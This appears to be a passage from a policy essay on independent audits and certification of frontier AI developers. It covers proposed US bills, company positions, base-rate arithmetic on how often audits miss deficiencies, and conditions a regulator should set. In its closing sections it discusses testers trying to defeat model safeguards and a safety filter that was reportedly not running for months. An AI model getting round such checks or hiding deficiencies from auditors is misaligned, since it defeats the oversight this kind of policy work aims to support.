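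They argue that a model can do damage without ever reaching a customer, through a combination of software, hardware and poor decisions, so a sound test of one model or audit of one product can miss it. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, whereas a certification auditor checks the client's measures. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI models or developers and would presumably gain business, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

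A more serious difficulty is that better access does not produce better tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is hard to be sure that results hold outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. The wider audits that Brundage and colleagues want would therefore be harder to make precise. Government testers would face the same problem.

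Civil society groups worry more about incentives. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the paper, told JPR's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

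Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws on AI auditors, believes that strong legal requirements can prevent empty testing. But she shares the concern about independence. Evaluators have told her they must be careful, "because we want them to let us back in". Unpaid evaluators face the same pressure, since they also need access to the next model.

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pool developers' fees and assign an auditor to each audit. This resembles the arrangement that improved pollution audits in Gujarat. JPR reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. But developers would opt in to the fees, so the ones most in need of an independent auditor could stay out.

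Miranda Bogen, who founded CDT's AI Governance Lab, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Somebody must have the power to order a fix when an evaluator finds a problem, and a certifier's only sanction is to suspend or withdraw the certificate.

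Other critics worry about long waits for assessment. The newsletter amuse describes a hypothetical country where three firms are qualified to inspect bridges, the wait is nine months, and engineers never learn why a design failed. A laboratory of twelve engineers cannot keep a scarce assessor on retainer as a company with billions in revenue can. The newsletter concedes that the FRONTIER Act would require IVOs only for the very largest developers. It asks for published waiting times, written reasons for refusals, and a decision on whether a developer may take valid evidence from one assessor to another.

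That last request is an argument for recognition. If few people can test a frontier model, a regulator wastes their time by having them read minutes that a competent auditor has already read. The newsletter also acknowledges the danger that developers free to change assessors may shop for an agreeable one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has also called for mandatory national safety requirements and for the leading developers to write industry standards together. If developers both wrote the standard and chose the assessor, a regulator would need to approve the standard, the assessor or both.

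Anthropic has circulated its own bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays an October Politico report that, under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them, provided the amount did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

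It would also have overridden some state laws, including California's, and this drew strong criticism. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the company would revise the text to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for independent evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi found this answer unacceptable because Anthropic had said that overriding state law should require a very strong federal standard, and the draft fell short of that.

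On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants risk assessments to cover internal training and use as well as release. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that met the new rules would still be liable for harm under existing law, even with a favourable assessment.

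Both companies have an interest in rules that they can afford to comply with and smaller rivals may not. Even so, Anthropic's latest position calls for stricter oversight than a certificate provides on nearly every point. A developer that says it wants employee-level scrutiny would find it hard to argue credibly that an annual audit of its products should be enough.

### What a pass is worth

Much of this dispute depends on how often assessors pass a developer that has a serious deficiency, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. Some invented figures show why this rate matters.

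Suppose 20 developers in every 100 have a serious deficiency. An audit passes 95% of the sound developers and 60% of the deficient ones. Then 76 sound developers and 12 deficient ones pass, and the chance that a developer with a pass is deficient is:

12 ÷ (12 + 76) ≈ 14%

The audit lowers the chance that a certified developer is deficient only from 20% to 14%. A stricter audit that passed 10% of deficient developers would let through 2 of them, and the chance would fall to 2 ÷ (2 + 76), or about 2.6%.

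Now suppose the regulator can also do its own review, which costs 5 units and finds 80% of the deficiencies that remain. Each deficiency that nobody finds costs society 100 units. The review is worth doing if the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

loss prevented = chance of deficiency × 0.8 × 100

| Share of deficient developers the audit passes | Chance of deficiency after a pass | Loss a review prevents | Is a review costing 5 worthwhile? |
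|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 20% | 16.0 | Yes |
| 60% | 13.6% | 10.9 | Yes |
| 25% | 6.2% | 4.9 | About even |
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.1 | No |

On these figures, an audit has to catch about three-quarters of deficient developers before the regulator can sensibly skip its review. Medicare's hospital accreditors appeared to miss 42 of 48 serious cases in fiscal 2019. If an audit missed as large a share of deficient developers, a certificate would lower the chance that a developer is deficient only from 20% to about 19%.

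The loss from a missed deficiency matters as much as the accuracy of the audit. If that loss is 1,000 units instead of 100, a review prevents a loss of about 20 units even after the strict audit, which is four times the review's cost. The audit would then have to catch nearly 98% of deficient developers to make the review unnecessary. Frontier AI laws cover events that could kill or injure more than 50 people, so regulators should probably assume the higher figure for the dangers those laws name. For paperwork faults, even 100 may be too high.

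The calculation also assumes that the review finds 80% of the deficiencies the audit missed. It may find far fewer if officials read the same documents as the auditor and the company has hidden the problem from both. At 40%, a review after the weaker audit prevents a loss of only 5.5 and barely covers its cost. The review should therefore use different methods from the audit, such as running technical tests, examining raw logs and making unannounced visits.

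### Six conditions

These figures, and the failures in other industries, suggest what a regulator should insist on before it gives a certificate any weight.

The certificate's scope must match the part of the company the regulator is reviewing. However good the audit is, an auditor who never visits the research division will pass developers with a deficiency there at the same rate as sound ones. In the example, 19 of the 20 deficient developers and 76 of the 80 sound ones would pass, so the chance of deficiency after a pass would be 19 ÷ 95, or 20%, the same as before the audit.

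An auditor's competence and independence determine whether an audit is strict or weak. Accreditation is evidence that a certifier can audit management systems, but the regulator should also ask who on the team has worked on frontier models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the White House accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Amazon and Anthropic, so she would benefit from stricter entry requirements for assessors, but the gap she describes is real.

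The regulator needs the full audit report, ideally straight from the certifier, because strict and weak audits can produce identical certificates. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and describe any material limit on their access. A regulator that accepts ISO certificates could ask for the same as a condition of recognition, with the developer's consent.

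Evidence also has to be recent. Suppose 1% of sound developers become deficient each month, perhaps because their procedures no longer suit a new model, and no deficiencies are fixed. After the strict audit, the chance of deficiency rises from 2.6% to about 6.4% in four months, which makes a review costing 5 worthwhile again. After a year it is nearly 14%, the same as right after the weak audit. More frequent checks are possible. Desai mentions a new offering that pairs SOC 2 reports with a certification for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

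Re-checking a sample is the only way to learn how good the audits are. There are few developers to compare, but each has thousands of records. If 15% of the risk reviews that a certifier accepted were in fact faulty, a second team that re-examined 20 of them at random, and recognised every fault, would find at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

A clean result would not prove that the auditor judged harder matters soundly, but a bad one would justify an immediate full review.

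Finally, the regulator must keep the power to inspect and to stop recognising an issuer's certificates. Ziosi et al., in a Carnegie Endowment report, describe SB 53 similarly, as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management and lets government bodies verify their claims. The power is of little use without staff who can exercise it, as the US Coast Guard found, so an AI regulator should do at least one complete bespoke review a year, even of a developer with excellent certificates.

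The regulator should give a certificate no credit for a part of its review if the scope does not match or the report is missing. If the scope matches and the full report is available but there are no re-checks, the certificate is useful background evidence and can shorten the questioning. The regulator should leave out a part of its own review only when all six conditions hold, and then only for a limited period.

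### Applying the conditions to each part of the review

The regulator can make this decision separately for each part of its review. The table covers a developer that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and, for security, either an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, with scopes like those developers publish today.

| Part of the review | What outside evidence could replace today | What the regulator should still do |
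|---|---|---|
| Governance records | Most checks of roles, training, document control and internal audits, wherever the scope reaches | Interview the people who can stop a release, and re-check a sample |
| General security | Routine checks of accounts, access approvals and logging on the systems covered | Confirm that the weights are in scope, and test against capable attackers |
| Capability tests | Only the check that tests took place and someone signed the results | Have specialists repeat or design the important tests |
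| Safeguards | Checks of how staff approve and record changes | Try to defeat the safeguards, and confirm that they are switched on |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Inspect directly |

The case for accepting a certificate is strongest for governance. Certification auditors are trained to check governance records, mistakes are usually easy to repair, and reviewing the records again takes scarce people away from testing models. If a developer's certificate covers its research division, a regulator could drop most of its own governance review now, provided it gets the auditors' report and re-checks a sample. If the certificate covers only the developer's products, the regulator can drop only the questions about products.

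Routine security is nearly as good a candidate for relying on certificates, especially where the developer has a SOC 2 Type II report. But if a state would want the developer's model weights, the regulator would have to commission skilled testers to attack the developer's systems, even if the developer is certified.

Skipping only the parts of a review that a certificate covers can be better than doing the full review or none of it. Suppose the shorter review costs 3 units instead of 5 and finds 70% of the remaining deficiencies instead of 80%. After the weaker audit, it prevents a loss of 9.5, for a net gain of 6.5, compared with 5.9 for the full review. The result would reverse if the omitted parts contained many of the deficiencies, so the regulator has to choose what to omit based on the danger involved rather than the amount of paperwork.

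No certificate today can replace the regulator's own assessment of dangerous capabilities, where a mistake would do the most harm. Gottheimer's argument is strongest here, at least for weapons knowledge that testers need a security clearance to assess. Licensed verifiers could do much of the remaining assessment, such as testing how well a model can hack, if someone other than the developer chose them and the regulator sometimes repeated their work.

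Safeguards need a live test because a filter with perfect paperwork may still not be running, as the eleven-month gap at Anthropic showed. The regulator could accept the certificate for the change history and spend the time saved trying to get dangerous answers out of the model.

The published certificate scopes mostly give a regulator nothing to accept for developers' internal use of their models. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence than an annual audit, because they would be in the building every day and could see an unreleased model in use months before a certifier's next visit. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made a similar commitment. But these evaluators would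 be there at the company's invitation, and familiarity may make them more lenient, as it seems to have done with factory auditors. A regulator relying on them should rotate them, have a say in who replaces them, and receive their reports directly.
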